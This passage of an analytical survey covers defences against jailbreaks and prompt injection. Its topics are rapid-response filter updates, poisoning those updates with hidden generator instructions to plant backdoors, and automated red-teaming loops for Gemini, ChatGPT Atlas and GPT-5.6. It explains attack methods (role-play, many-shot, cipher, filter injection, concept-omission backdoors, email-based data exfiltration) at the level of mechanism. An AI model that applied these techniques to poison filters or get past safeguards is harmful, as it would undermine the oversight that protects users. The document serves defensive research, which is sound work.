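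Choosing versions by trial and error also takes more computation. Ding and colleagues did not test their method on datasets as large as ImageNet because training a pool of candidates would have taken too much computation.

### Related systems

A seller can also distribute different versions of a model at the same time. *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Users* (2021) gives each buyer a slightly different copy, so that an attack developed on one copy is less likely to work on another. Several buyers, or one buyer under several names, can combine what they learn from their copies. This resembles an attacker combining several leaked versions of one service, except that the buyers can only query their copies and don't have the weights. *Adaptive Attractors* (2023) considers how to defend such copies against buyers who work together.

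Shin, Yun and Bae (2026) proposed a faster recovery method that keeps almost all of the leaked network in *Fast adversarial robustness recovery from model parameter exposure*. The owner inserts a small module near the input and keeps the original weights fixed while training the module to correct the internal features of attacked images, using adversarial examples computed on the leaked model. After each further leak, the owner resets the module and trains it again. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, one network reached 90.4% accuracy on ordinary images and 84.8% on images attacked through the leaked model.

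Shin and colleagues also tested attackers who keep up to 30 leaked models and combine them. Accuracy stayed stable if the owner trained the module on attacks that averaged the leaked models' gradients, but it dropped sharply after 10 to 12 leaks if the owner averaged the models' weights instead. They compare the 30 leaks with the eight to ten that they attribute to Neo, but the numbers measure different things because Neo's figure, the NBR, depends on a 20% limit for targeted attacks. They describe no test of Neo under their own conditions.

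Their method also seems easier to imitate than Neo. Only the module and a few related settings change from one version to the next, and the owner can train the module with 5% of the data. An attacker who has 10% of the data, as Shan and colleagues assume, could probably train similar modules on the leaked network and compute attacks on those. The tests use attacks computed on the leaked models themselves, so they don't show whether a new module would resist attacks computed on similar modules.

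## Updating a language-model filter from a few jailbreaks, and poisoning the update

When a new jailbreak appears, the developer of a language model may have only a handful of examples to learn from. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose a way to update a model's defences from so few. They point out that attackers have publicly broken some of the best jailbreak defences within hours of release. They argue that developers could watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind they find, instead of trying to build a model that resists all of them.

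In Peng and colleagues' system, an input filter reads each prompt before the main model does and blocks it if it looks harmful. The filter is a language model trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. A slower check looks for harmful answers that the main model has already given. They assume that the developer can't run this check before sending an answer, because it may cost too much, take too long or need a person.

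When the check finds a successful jailbreak, another language model, the generator, writes many variants that use the same strategy to ask for other harmful things. If the jailbreak presents a request for hacking instructions as a scene in a screenplay, a variant might present a request for forged documents the same way. The developer labels all the variants unsafe, adds harmless prompts labelled safe, and updates the filter with both.

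### Six strategies and five ways to update

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six existing jailbreak strategies. They also made an altered version of each to imitate attackers who adapt an old jailbreak to get past a new defence.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second language model rewrites a request until the target complies | Adds translated and misspelled words |
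| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks for an agreeable opening |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Sends the request in code | Uses a different code |

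They generated one set of jailbreaks for the defender to learn from and two for testing, one using the same strategies and one using the altered versions. Each set covered 100 harmful requests, and no request appeared in more than one set. The filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in turn. The main results are averages over these three models.

At first, none of the many-shot prompts got past the filter. The researchers then added text telling the filter that each message was safe, and the filter followed this instruction. A filter built from a language model can therefore be vulnerable to prompt injection, like the model it protects.

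They compared five ways of using the observed jailbreaks and their variants:

- Fine-tuning trains the filter further on them.
- Text patterns, written by a language model, block any prompt that matches one.
- A simple classifier works on a numerical summary of each prompt.
- The filter's own instructions can include the five known jailbreaks most similar to the new prompt.
- A short reminder added to the user's prompt can steer the main model away from complying.

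### The effect of one example

Fine-tuning worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for the altered versions. If 48% of jailbreaks had succeeded before the update, the success rate would fall to below 0.2% for the same strategies and below 3.2% (about one attempt in 31) for the altered versions.

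Text patterns also cut attack success more than fifteenfold for the same strategies, but they did much worse on the altered versions. A pattern matches particular wording, so rewording an attack can avoid it. Most methods improved when the defender saw more examples.

Much of the benefit came from the number of variants. With one observed jailbreak per strategy and no variants, jailbreaks succeeded 12% of the time against the fine-tuned filter, averaged over both test sets. With 1,000 attempts at variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues repeated examples when there were fewer variants, so that every filter trained on the same amount of data, and the improvement must come from the variety of examples.

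The quality of the generator mattered less. Switching from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though some larger generators did worse than smaller ones. The other four methods gained little from a better generator.

A filter can also stop jailbreaks by blocking nearly everything, so Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real prompts that people sent to ChatGPT. All five methods raised the refusal rate. Peng and colleagues describe the rise from fine-tuning as minimal, which is partly because they set the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training prompts unchanged. The test probably makes fine-tuning look slightly better than it is, because the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge,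 and a real service may receive prompts unlike either set.

In the benchmark, the defender trains on all the strategies in a single update, so the results don't show whether a filter updated every week would forget older jailbreaks. The researchers also prepared the altered jailbreaks in advance instead of searching for ones that beat the updated filter, so the factor of 15 may shrink against an attacker who keeps trying, as the benefit of further training did in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

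Like Barth and colleagues' reactive defender, rapid response can't undo a catastrophic first attack, and it requires the developer to notice each new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues expect jailbreaks to be easier to notice if most people who find them report them, or if attackers first try them on minor requests.

### Rapid updates in use

Anthropic, which employed some of the researchers behind rapid response, has adopted a form of it. In May 2025 it introduced stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described its approach as making the model harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks that succeed and improving the defences over time. It wrote that it expected people to find new jailbreaks.

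This system's filters are Constitutional Classifiers, which check both prompts and answers. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples of harmful and harmless conversations, generated from a written list of what to block and allow. Anthropic can therefore change what the filters cover by editing the list and generating new examples.

Anthropic can learn of new jailbreaks in several ways. Its report on the ASL-3 deployment safeguards lists a bug bounty, which pays people who report jailbreaks, and contractors who watch public forums and black markets. It also mentions "a range of rapid response options with different tradeoffs". The companion report on activating the safeguards adds offline monitoring, which examines conversations after they take place. For one bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, researchers attacked an updated version of the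 filters before the public release.

Some improvements need a new design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes further tests that found two kinds of attack on the earlier filters, and presents a replacement that is more robust, needs less computation and refuses fewer harmless requests. The earlier system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. In its 2026 description of the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic presents filters as one layer alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, and notes that the filters may change as it learns how they behave in use.

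Developers can also search for jailbreaks themselves, for instance by training a model to attack their own model. But a system that learns from its users' jailbreaks lets attackers influence what it learns. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew the method might find ways to exploit it.

### Jailbreaks written for the training set

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this warning experimentally in *Rapid Poison*. They state that Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards use the rapid response framework and that OpenAI has proposed a similar process for AI agents. The first author lists affiliations with Princeton and Anthropic, but the team tested a reconstruction of the method, not any company's own system.

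The attacker can submit jailbreaks that the developer will collect, and can rewrite them in any way that keeps them working. The attacker can't change the harmless training prompts or any labels. The attack doesn't require the filter's weights.

Huang and colleagues' attacker exploits the generator by hiding instructions in a submitted jailbreak. The instructions lead the generator to write harmless text of the attacker's choosing instead of variants. The pipeline then labels this text unsafe, because it treats all of the generator's output as jailbreaks. The altered jailbreak still works, so it passes the developer's checks. A language model acting as judge rated 97% of the altered jailbreaks harmful, compared with 90% of the originals.

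Peng and colleagues had already seen something similar happen by accident. They asked a generator for variants of a jailbreak that requested bomb-making instructions, and one of the results was a question about how to build a warning device for emergencies. A filter trained on that example learns to classify a harmless question as unsafe.

In the experiments, the defender trained Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 generated examples and 3,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The generated examples came from 900 collected jailbreaks, 300 from each of three strategies, so each jailbreak produced 3.33 examples on average. To poison a share p of N training examples when each jailbreak produces α examples, the attacker needs

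$$r=\frac{pN}{\alpha}=\frac{0.01\times 6000}{3.33}\approx 18$$

submissions for 1% of the training set. That is 2% of all the collected jailbreaks. The actual share of poisoned data was lower than 1%, because the hidden instructions sometimes failed.

The defence learns quickly because the developer makes variants of each submission, but the more variants the developer makes, the fewer submissions an attacker needs to poison it. In Peng and colleagues' test with one example per strategy, each example was used in about 1,000 attempts to generate variants. One poisoned example could then corrupt about a sixth of all the jailbreak data.

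### Harmless prompts that the filter learned to block

Huang and colleagues first tried to make the filter block certain harmless prompts. If a feature such as a format or a company name appears often in examples labelled unsafe, the filter may learn to treat the feature itself as a sign of danger. They report these results with 1% of the training data poisoned:

| Target | Targeted prompts blocked | Other harmless prompts blocked |
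|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 0–23%, depending on the format |
| One of five subjects | 47–98%, average 77.8% | 4.7% on average for other subjects |
| Mentions of ChatGPT | 98% | 19% of prompts that mention Claude |

Without poisoning, the updated filter blocked almost none of the prompts in the format and subject tests. Professional law had the highest figure among the five subjects, at 98%.

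An attack on one subject or company could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a service refuses 0.38% of its traffic, and questions on the targeted subject make up 0.1% of that traffic. Blocking all of those questions would raise the refusal rate to at most 0.48%. A developer would have to measure refusals by subject to detect the attack.

An attack that makes the filter block ordinary prompts of every kind would be more obvious, but the size of its effect is less clear. The paper's introduction reports that the filter blocked up to 88% of these prompts with 1% of the data poisoned, while a later passage gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. The clean filter blocked between 0.8% and 3.2%. No company could keep the poisoned filter in use for long. Huang and colleagues suggest that the developer might loosen the filter's threshold in response, which would let more real jailbreaks through.

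### Why a missing concept can come to look safe

The attacker's other aim was to create a backdoor, a feature that makes the filter allow harmful prompts containing it. The attacker can't do this by simply adding the feature to its examples, because they are all labelled unsafe and would teach the filter to block prompts with that feature.

Huang and colleagues found that the attacker can instead leave the concept out of the poisoned examples, which otherwise resemble ordinary requests that usually contain it. Similar requests that contain the concept are labelled safe in the training data, so the filter learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety.

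A filter with three features and invented scores shows how this could happen. It starts each prompt at −2, adds 4 for harmful wording, adds 4 for resemblance to a certain kind of ordinary request, and subtracts 7 if the concept is present. It blocks the prompt if the final score is above zero.

| Prompt | Score | Decision | Label in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ordinary request | −2 | Allow | Safe |
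| Harmful request | −2 + 4 = 2 | Block | Unsafe |
| Request of the certain kind, with the concept | −2 + 4 − 7 = −5 | Allow | Safe |
| Request of the certain kind, without the concept | −2 + 4 = 2 | Block | Unsafe (poisoned) |
| Harmful request with the concept added | −2 + 4 − 7 = −5 | Allow | None |

Before the attack, the filter could separate safe prompts from unsafe ones by harmful wording alone. With the poisoned examples added, only the concept distinguishes the third row from the fourth, so the filter has to treat it as a sign of safety.

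The filter gets every training label right, and a test on similar data would show no errors. It fails only on the last row, a combination that never appears in training. A filter that added 10 for harmful wording would match the same labels and still block the last prompt, with a score of 1, but the training data gives no reason to prefer that filter.

Huang and colleagues offer this contrast as a hypothesis, and several of their results support it. With one concept, the poisoned filter missed 96% of plainly harmful requests. It missed 98% when the requests expressed a related concept in words that never appeared in training, so it had learned more than a fixed phrase. With another concept, references to a popular series of novels, it missed 87% of harmful requests and 55% of PAIR jailbreaks, compared with 6% and 0% for clean filters. The miss rate on PAIR jailbreaks fell from 55% to about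 15% when only the characters' names were inserted, without being fitted into the text.

They also found that harmful prompts containing the concept moved towards the region where the filter's later layers represent harmless prompts. Random text of the same length had no such effect.

The backdoor worked even on jailbreak strategies that the same update had taught the filter to recognise. During training, accuracy on separate test jailbreaks reached at least 90% for every strategy, so a developer who looked only at this figure would have considered the update a success.

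The generator is a convenient way to get examples into the training data, but the backdoor doesn't depend on it. When Huang and colleagues put their examples directly into the training set, the filter missed 94–100% of jailbreaks that contained the concept and 62–63% of plainly harmful requests. The attack also worked on Prompt Guard 2, a much smaller filter.

The attacker took the text for the backdoor from WildChat, the same public collection that supplied the defender's harmless examples. A real attacker might not have this advantage, because a company may use private data. The experiments cover only one update, so they don't show whether later updates with clean data would remove the backdoor. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which backdoors survived retraining.

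### Screening submissions and hardening the generator

One remedy is to have another language model inspect each submission for hidden instructions before it reaches the generator. In Huang and colleagues' test, this screen caught about 90% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. If it catches 90%, about two of 18 poisoned submissions would get through. It did worse on some attacks, missing 24% of one kind.

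Removing the hidden instructions while keeping the jailbreak worked less well. In 35% of the detected cases the cleaning step deleted everything, and in 56% it left traces of the instructions. A developer could discard every flagged submission, but would then lose some real jailbreaks.

The other remedy was a generator trained to resist prompt injection, Meta SecAlign 70B. It stopped the attack on professional law, reducing the share of harmless questions blocked from 98% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested it only against this attack. They consider their attacks a lower bound because they wrote the hidden instructions by hand and didn't adapt them to the new generator.

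Nasr and colleagues' search got past a SecAlign model in most cases, which supports this caution. But their attacker could see whether each attempt had worked. An attacker who submits jailbreaks to a company can't see what the company's private generator writes, and may have to practise on a copy of it. The attack on a hardened generator is therefore plausible but untested.

Checking the generator's output also seems worth trying. The poisoned examples are harmless texts labelled unsafe, so another model could be used to check whether each one requests something harmful. This would also catch accidental errors, such as the question about the emergency warning device. Huang and colleagues mention this kind of filtering but warn that it could remove unusual variants, which are often the most useful. They also doubt that adding more harmless prompts to the training set would be enough, because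 the developer might need so many that updates became slow.

They conclude that rapid response can't combine fast adaptation, good performance on ordinary prompts and resistance to poisoned data, but their experiments don't establish this. The experiments show that a pipeline without protection against prompt injection fails badly, and the result with SecAlign suggests that a better-protected one might achieve all three, at least against the attacks they tried. Before publication, they disclosed the findings to the organisations they thought might be directly affected, and received approval to publish.

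### How much poisoning a learner can recover from

Huang and colleagues studied one update, but an attacker can try again at every later one. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when a learner that updates many times can still approach the right answer. They study methods that use regularization to keep each new model close to the previous one.

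Their simplest example has a single number to learn. Suppose its true value is 10, the learner starts at 0, and each update moves the estimate halfway to the new data. The attacker raises the data by 2 every time, so the learner always sees 12 instead of 10. Its estimates are 0, 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25 and so on, approaching 12. In general, if update t keeps a fraction c_t of the old estimate, the average error after T updates is

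$$m_T=\Delta+\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}c_t\Big)(m_0-\Delta)$$

where Δ is the attacker's shift and m₀ the error at the start. If the product shrinks to zero, the error approaches Δ. If it doesn't, part of the initial error remains even without an attack. A learner that is cautious enough to ignore the attacker is also too cautious to learn.

The attacker can keep the error from shrinking by poisoning only some of the updates. If the attacker shifts a tenth of the updates by 2, a learner that averages all its data has an error of 0.2, however many updates it receives. If the attacker stops after ten poisoned updates, the error falls to 0.02 after 1,000 updates and keeps shrinking.

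Random noise with no consistent direction is less dangerous, because it averages out. If the noise has variance M, the average of T updates has variance M/T. This shrinks unless M grows at least as fast as T. Hu and Duan distinguish the following cases:

| Updates poisoned | Size of each poisoning | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Consistent | No guarantee of recovery |
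| A constant share | Grows at least as fast as the number of updates | Any | No guarantee of recovery |
| A fixed number | May grow as fast as the number of updates, or faster | Any | Recovery with a check on recent updates |
| A constant share | Limited | None on average | Recovery, faster with extra protection |

The negative results mean that for some learning problems, no method of this kind can guarantee recovery. They don't mean that every poisoned learner fails, and they don't cover a defender who can compare each update with trusted data from elsewhere.

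To defend against attacks on a fixed number of updates, Hu and Duan propose comparing each change in the model with the change before it. A large change alone could come from a poisoned update or from a clean one that corrects an earlier attack. Their score removes the influence of everything before the last two updates. If the score is unusually high, the learner undoes both updates.

In linear regression, the remaining error is provably at most proportional to K²/T when K of T updates are poisoned. If the attacker poisons twice as many updates, the learner needs four times as many in total for the same guarantee. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ten of 100 updates poisoned, the check detected every attack, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to its level without an attack.

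Discarding updates does not help if the attacker poisons nearly all of them. When the noise is frequent but has no consistent direction, the attacker does most damage by concentrating it in directions where the data provide little information about the right answer, because a small disturbance there changes the model a lot. Hu and Duan therefore strengthen the regularization in those directions. In a test on CIFAR-100, this sped up learning and limited the loss of accuracy.

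A replay method, which stored clean old examples, withstood occasional shifts better than ordinary regularization because the old examples pulled the model back. It did much worse under frequent noise.

These results apply only loosely to language-model filters. Hu and Duan's attacker knows the current model and the data for each update, and tries to make the model worse in general, whereas Huang and colleagues' attacker knows less and leaves most of the filter's behaviour unchanged. Sixty poisoned examples among 6,000 may not change the weights enough to stand out, especially when the same update also trains the filter on a new kind of jailbreak. But the warning about consistent shifts probably applies to these filters too. If an attacker can add a few examples to every update, all shifting the filter in the same direction, frequent updating alone won't remove their effect.

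### Influence without access

An attacker can poison a filter through its training data without access to its scores or weights. A company could therefore keep the weights perfectly secure and still train a backdoor into them. The attacker needs to know roughly how the company updates its filter, which may be public, and to get some examples into the next update. A few ordinary queries can then show whether the attack worked.

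The company can limit how much any one person adds to an update, though an attacker may use several accounts. Bug bounty reports may be easier to trace to a person than jailbreaks caught in anonymous traffic. The company can also test each new filter on harmful requests combined with many harmless topics, the combination missing from the training data in the example above. These steps take time, and users can keep using the new jailbreak until the update is ready.

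If the company discovers that an update was poisoned, restoring the previous filter removes the backdoor but also lets through the jailbreaks that the update had blocked. To keep the rest of the update, the company has to retrain the filter without the poisoned examples, which it can do only if it has recorded which submission each generated example came from.

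## Training an attacker and a defender in turn

A developer who invents attacks in-house doesn't have to wait for users to find them, and gives outsiders fewer chances to poison the training data. The usual method is to train one language model to attack another, retrain the second on the attacks that worked, and repeat. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* that both models need to keep changing, because an attacker that can reliably break a fixed model gains little by looking for new attacks.

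### From ten papers to a trained attacker

For a warm-up, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o read ten papers on jailbreaks, along with any published code, and summarise the strategy in each. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, then applied these strategies to harmful requests, called goals, from a set of 4,000. The defender was RR, a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened by altering its internal representations.

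Two more models judged the defender's answers. A jailbreak counted as successful only if Llama Guard 3 classified the answer as unsafe and Qwen2.5-72B scored it at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness. Successes went into one store and failures into another.

For each goal, the attacker receives a record of the strategies and prompts that failed, with the defender's answers. It has to work out what went wrong, then revise the strategy or propose a new one. It makes eight new attempts per goal on the first pass and one on each later pass, and any new failures are added to the record. The researchers fine-tune the attacker on the successful attacks halfway through the loop and again at the end.

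The loop stops when the attacker has succeeded on 95% of the goals or completed five passes. Another model then writes a refusal for each successful jailbreak, and the researchers train the defender on these refusals. They mix in 20,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the defender's helpfulness, and a set of prompts to discourage needless refusals.

Wang and colleagues always restart from the original defender and use all the successful attacks collected so far, which limits forgetting. Barth and colleagues' reactive defender also takes account of every past attack, not only the latest. Wang and colleagues ran the cycle twice, a number they chose for convenience, and they warn that more cycles could still cause catastrophic forgetting.

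### Success rates round by round

The main test used 100 goals that had been kept out of training. The attacker made eight attempts at each goal and needed only one to succeed.

| Attacker | Defender | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|
| After the warm-up | Original | 55% |
| After its first round of training | Original | 73% |
| After its first round of training | After the first update | 4% |
| After its second round of training | After the first update | 9% |
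| After its second round of training | After the second update | 7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first update. The second made a difference of two goals in 100, which could be chance. The final 7% also favours the defender, because it was measured after the defender's update and before the attacker could train again. The comparable figure after the first update was 4%, and it rose to 9% once the attacker had trained again. Wang and colleagues didn't train a third attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how far the 7% would rise.

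The success rate would also rise with more attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 7% over eight attempts would mean about 0.9% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would break a goal about 60% of the time. That is an upper estimate because some goals are harder than others, but eight attempts is few for a determined attacker.

Wang and colleagues also tested the attacker on LAT, another hardened version of Llama 3 8B, without training it on that model. The attacker succeeded on 39% of the goals after the warm-up, 57% after the first round of training and 60% after the second. Training against one defended model therefore helped it attack another, though this was probably easier because both derive from Llama 3 8B.

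The defender's updates had mixed results against published attacks. An attack from one of the ten papers disguises requests as computer code, and its success rate fell from 68.5% to zero after a single update. The researchers also tried five attacks left out of the warm-up. Four of these had almost no success against the original defender, so there was little to improve. The fifth uses the model's output probabilities to search for text that makes it comply. The attack's success rate was 100% against the original defender, 96% after the first update and 38% after the second.

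So the update that cut the trained attacker's success from 73% to 4% had hardly any effect on this other attack. But the 100% comes from a rule-based check, and a language model used as a judge classed most of these attacks as failures even against the original defender. The later figures may therefore also overstate the harm.

On average, the two updates do not appear to have made the defender less helpful. Its average score on eleven tests of general ability was 56.20% before them and 56.32% after. But its score fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on school mathematics problems, from 60.1% to 54.1% on following precise instructions, and from 57.2% to 50.6% on one programming test. Gains on other tests offset these losses, mostly on another programming test and on recognising hate speech. None of the eleven tests measures how often the defender refuses harmless requests.

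### Google's loop for Gemini

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe automated attacks that Google has run on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The attacker plants text in an email or calendar entry that Gemini will read for a user, to try to make Gemini send the attacker the user's private information, such as a passport number. The same text has to work across many conversations the attacker hasn't seen.

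Some of the attacks use only Gemini's final output, and others also use the probability of the output the attacker wants. The researchers ran these attacks on Gemini 2.0, had a model expand the successful texts into thousands of variants, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the variants paired with safe responses. In this case, the defence changed when the next model came out. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar test measures how well the defence works on a new tool.

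They then ran three attack methods from scratch on the new model. TAP has a language model write many versions of the text and keep the ones that bring Gemini's response closest to the target. Actor-Critic revises the text using feedback from a second model, and Beam Search adds random fragments that raise the probability of success. The table shows the best text each method found.

| Attack | Sees probabilities | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
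|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | No | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | Yes | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | Yes | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but an attacker would use TAP, which needed no more queries than before and still worked almost every time on the calendar task.

Before these tests, Shi and colleagues had tried texts optimized against Gemini 2.0 on Gemini 2.5. The texts' success rate dropped from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers acknowledge that without the new attacks they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

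All these figures are for the model alone, without the safeguards Google adds in its products. With an added warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had reduced TAP's success to 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0, so most of that protection came from the warning. The warning would also hinder a user who wants the model to share such information with someone they trust.

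### OpenAI's loops for Atlas and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that around the time Atlas launched in October 2025, users were posting prompt injections that worked on it.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to make attacks that work. The attacker can try out an injection in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returns everything the Atlas agent did and its full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users. In December, after this attacker found a new class of injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and released the new version to all Atlas users.

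OpenAI describes this training as continuous but gives no schedule. It also gives no success rates before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. Its one example is an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Experts quoted by Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, called the risk "a feature not a bug".

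In July 2026, OpenAI published figures for a larger version of the method in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The attacker, also called GPT-Red, was trained at the same time as a group of defenders, with about as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red can edit one tool response or a few unprotected files. It sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace, and it can test its attacks on the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees the full record of what the defender did, often with the probability of each word in it.

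OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It had used earlier versions of the attacker for each production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Either way, the defence changed with each new model. The two documents report these results for GPT-5.6:

| Test | Share of attacks resisted |
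|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in the user's own messages | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red's new attacks on scenarios from a 2025 contest | Over 96% |
| Text that imitates the defender's own reasoning | Over 90% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | Just over 50% to 89% |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | 100%, after correcting one grading error |

The fourth row is a harder test than the first and probably a more informative one. The first row alone would suggest that the problem is nearly solved. For part of the fourth-row test, Wallace and colleagues sorted GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept all agentic coding tasks out of this training. Grading errors and ambiguous cases stop any model from reaching 100% on some of these tests, so the true figures may be somewhat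 better.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities didn't suffer and that it checked for needless refusals.

### Has the defender only learned this attacker's habits?

The Gemini results suggest that this is part of the explanation. Old texts succeeded 18% of the time against the updated model, while the best new text succeeded 94.6% on the calendar task. The gap is large, but it isn't an exact measure because the two tests used different tasks. Even the new texts came from the same three methods that Google had used to produce the training data. Shi and colleagues conclude that the protection against other methods is "unquantifiable".

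Defenders learn to resist more than fixed wordings. In Wang and colleagues' first round, about a quarter of the successful strategies used fiction or role-play. After the update, these made up less than 5% of the attacker's successes, and it had to rely on other approaches, such as neutral technical language. The defender seems to have learned to resist the whole category. Gemini's better results against Actor-Critic on the calendar task, which it had not trained on, also suggest that defenders learn more than specific wordings.

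### Has the attacker stopped exploring?

A success rate also falls if the attacker gets worse or gets stuck. In early experiments by Wallace and colleagues with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Training the attacker against a defender that never changed had a similar effect. They found that a varied group of defenders encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. Attacks made for one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, so the attacker had learned more than one strategy.

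The researchers also saved versions of both models during training and ran the attackers against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders, so a falling success rate against the newest defender can't be the result of the attacker getting worse.

Wang and colleagues' nearest equivalent is the test on LAT, where the attacker's success rate rose by only three points in the second round. The training method may explain the small gain, because the attacker trains only on its successful attacks, and few attacks succeed against a strong defender.

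A search can also fail because it gets poor feedback. On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues tested eight added defences against each of the three attack methods. In eight of these 24 combinations, attacks developed without the defence worked better than attacks developed to beat it. They suspect something like gradient masking. This might also explain Beam Search's 0% success rate on the calendar task, since TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time there.

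### How different is an outside attacker?

The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. Wang and colleagues first used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which succeeded on only 8% of the goals after training. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model succeeded on 78% against the same original defender. A developer who had tried only the weaker attacker might have decided that the defender needed no further work.

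OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, is probably stronger than most people who would try to break its models. Against the older GPT-5.1, it succeeded in 84% of the contest scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. Wallace and colleagues accept that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red hasn't found. GPT-5.6 resisted all the contestants' attacks, but this doesn't rule out new kinds, because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for earlier models. The same sort of replay made Gemini 2.5 look better than it was. A new contest against GPT-5.6 would be a much stronger test.

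Nasr and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support this caution. Nasr had worked on the Gemini report, so the team's automated search wasn't quite an outsider's test, but members of the public also broke a version of the model in the team's contest.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside security researchers reported in 2025. The attack looked like a routine work email about restructuring, and it worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, so it also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. For instance, if the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, the system asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

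This also limits what a customer can learn from a model's attack success rate. If 4% of attacks succeed, the model may do little harm when another part of the system stops the dangerous action, but a great deal of harm when nothing stops it.

### Privileged access and a leak

If an attacker that can read the defender's hidden reasoning still fails, an outsider who searches in the same way with less information should fail too. This holds only if the attacker uses the extra information well. TAP had less information than Beam Search but did far better against Gemini 2.5, so extra access doesn't guarantee a stronger test.

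The results also don't show what would happen if the weights leaked. Wang and colleagues' attacker sees only the defender's answers. Google's attacks and GPT-Red use probabilities at most, and OpenAI lists full access to its own models as part of a long-term plan. Shi and colleagues ran preliminary tests of a gradient-based method but dropped it because Beam Search found successful texts more efficiently. Gradients may therefore matter less here than for image classifiers, although preliminary tests of one method are weak evidence.

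The part of a thief's advantage that comes from unlimited private testing is easier to estimate. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as human attackers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and much better when it could test attacks on the defender first. They didn't compare attackers who had the hidden reasoning with attackers who didn't, so the value of that information remains unknown.

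An attacker may not need the exact system either. GPT-Red received a description and a close simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on the simulation, it attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its aims, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. Stolen weights would help an outsider build this kind of simulation.

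OpenAI describes its access to the hidden reasoning as an advantage over outside attackers, and a leak would remove much of that advantage. Few thieves could afford to train an attacker on GPT-Red's scale, but Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight graphics processors. The trained attacker is also a new secret to protect. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. GPT-Red can break nearly all of the company's models up to GPT-5.5, so anyone who stole it could immediately use it against customers who still rely on those models.
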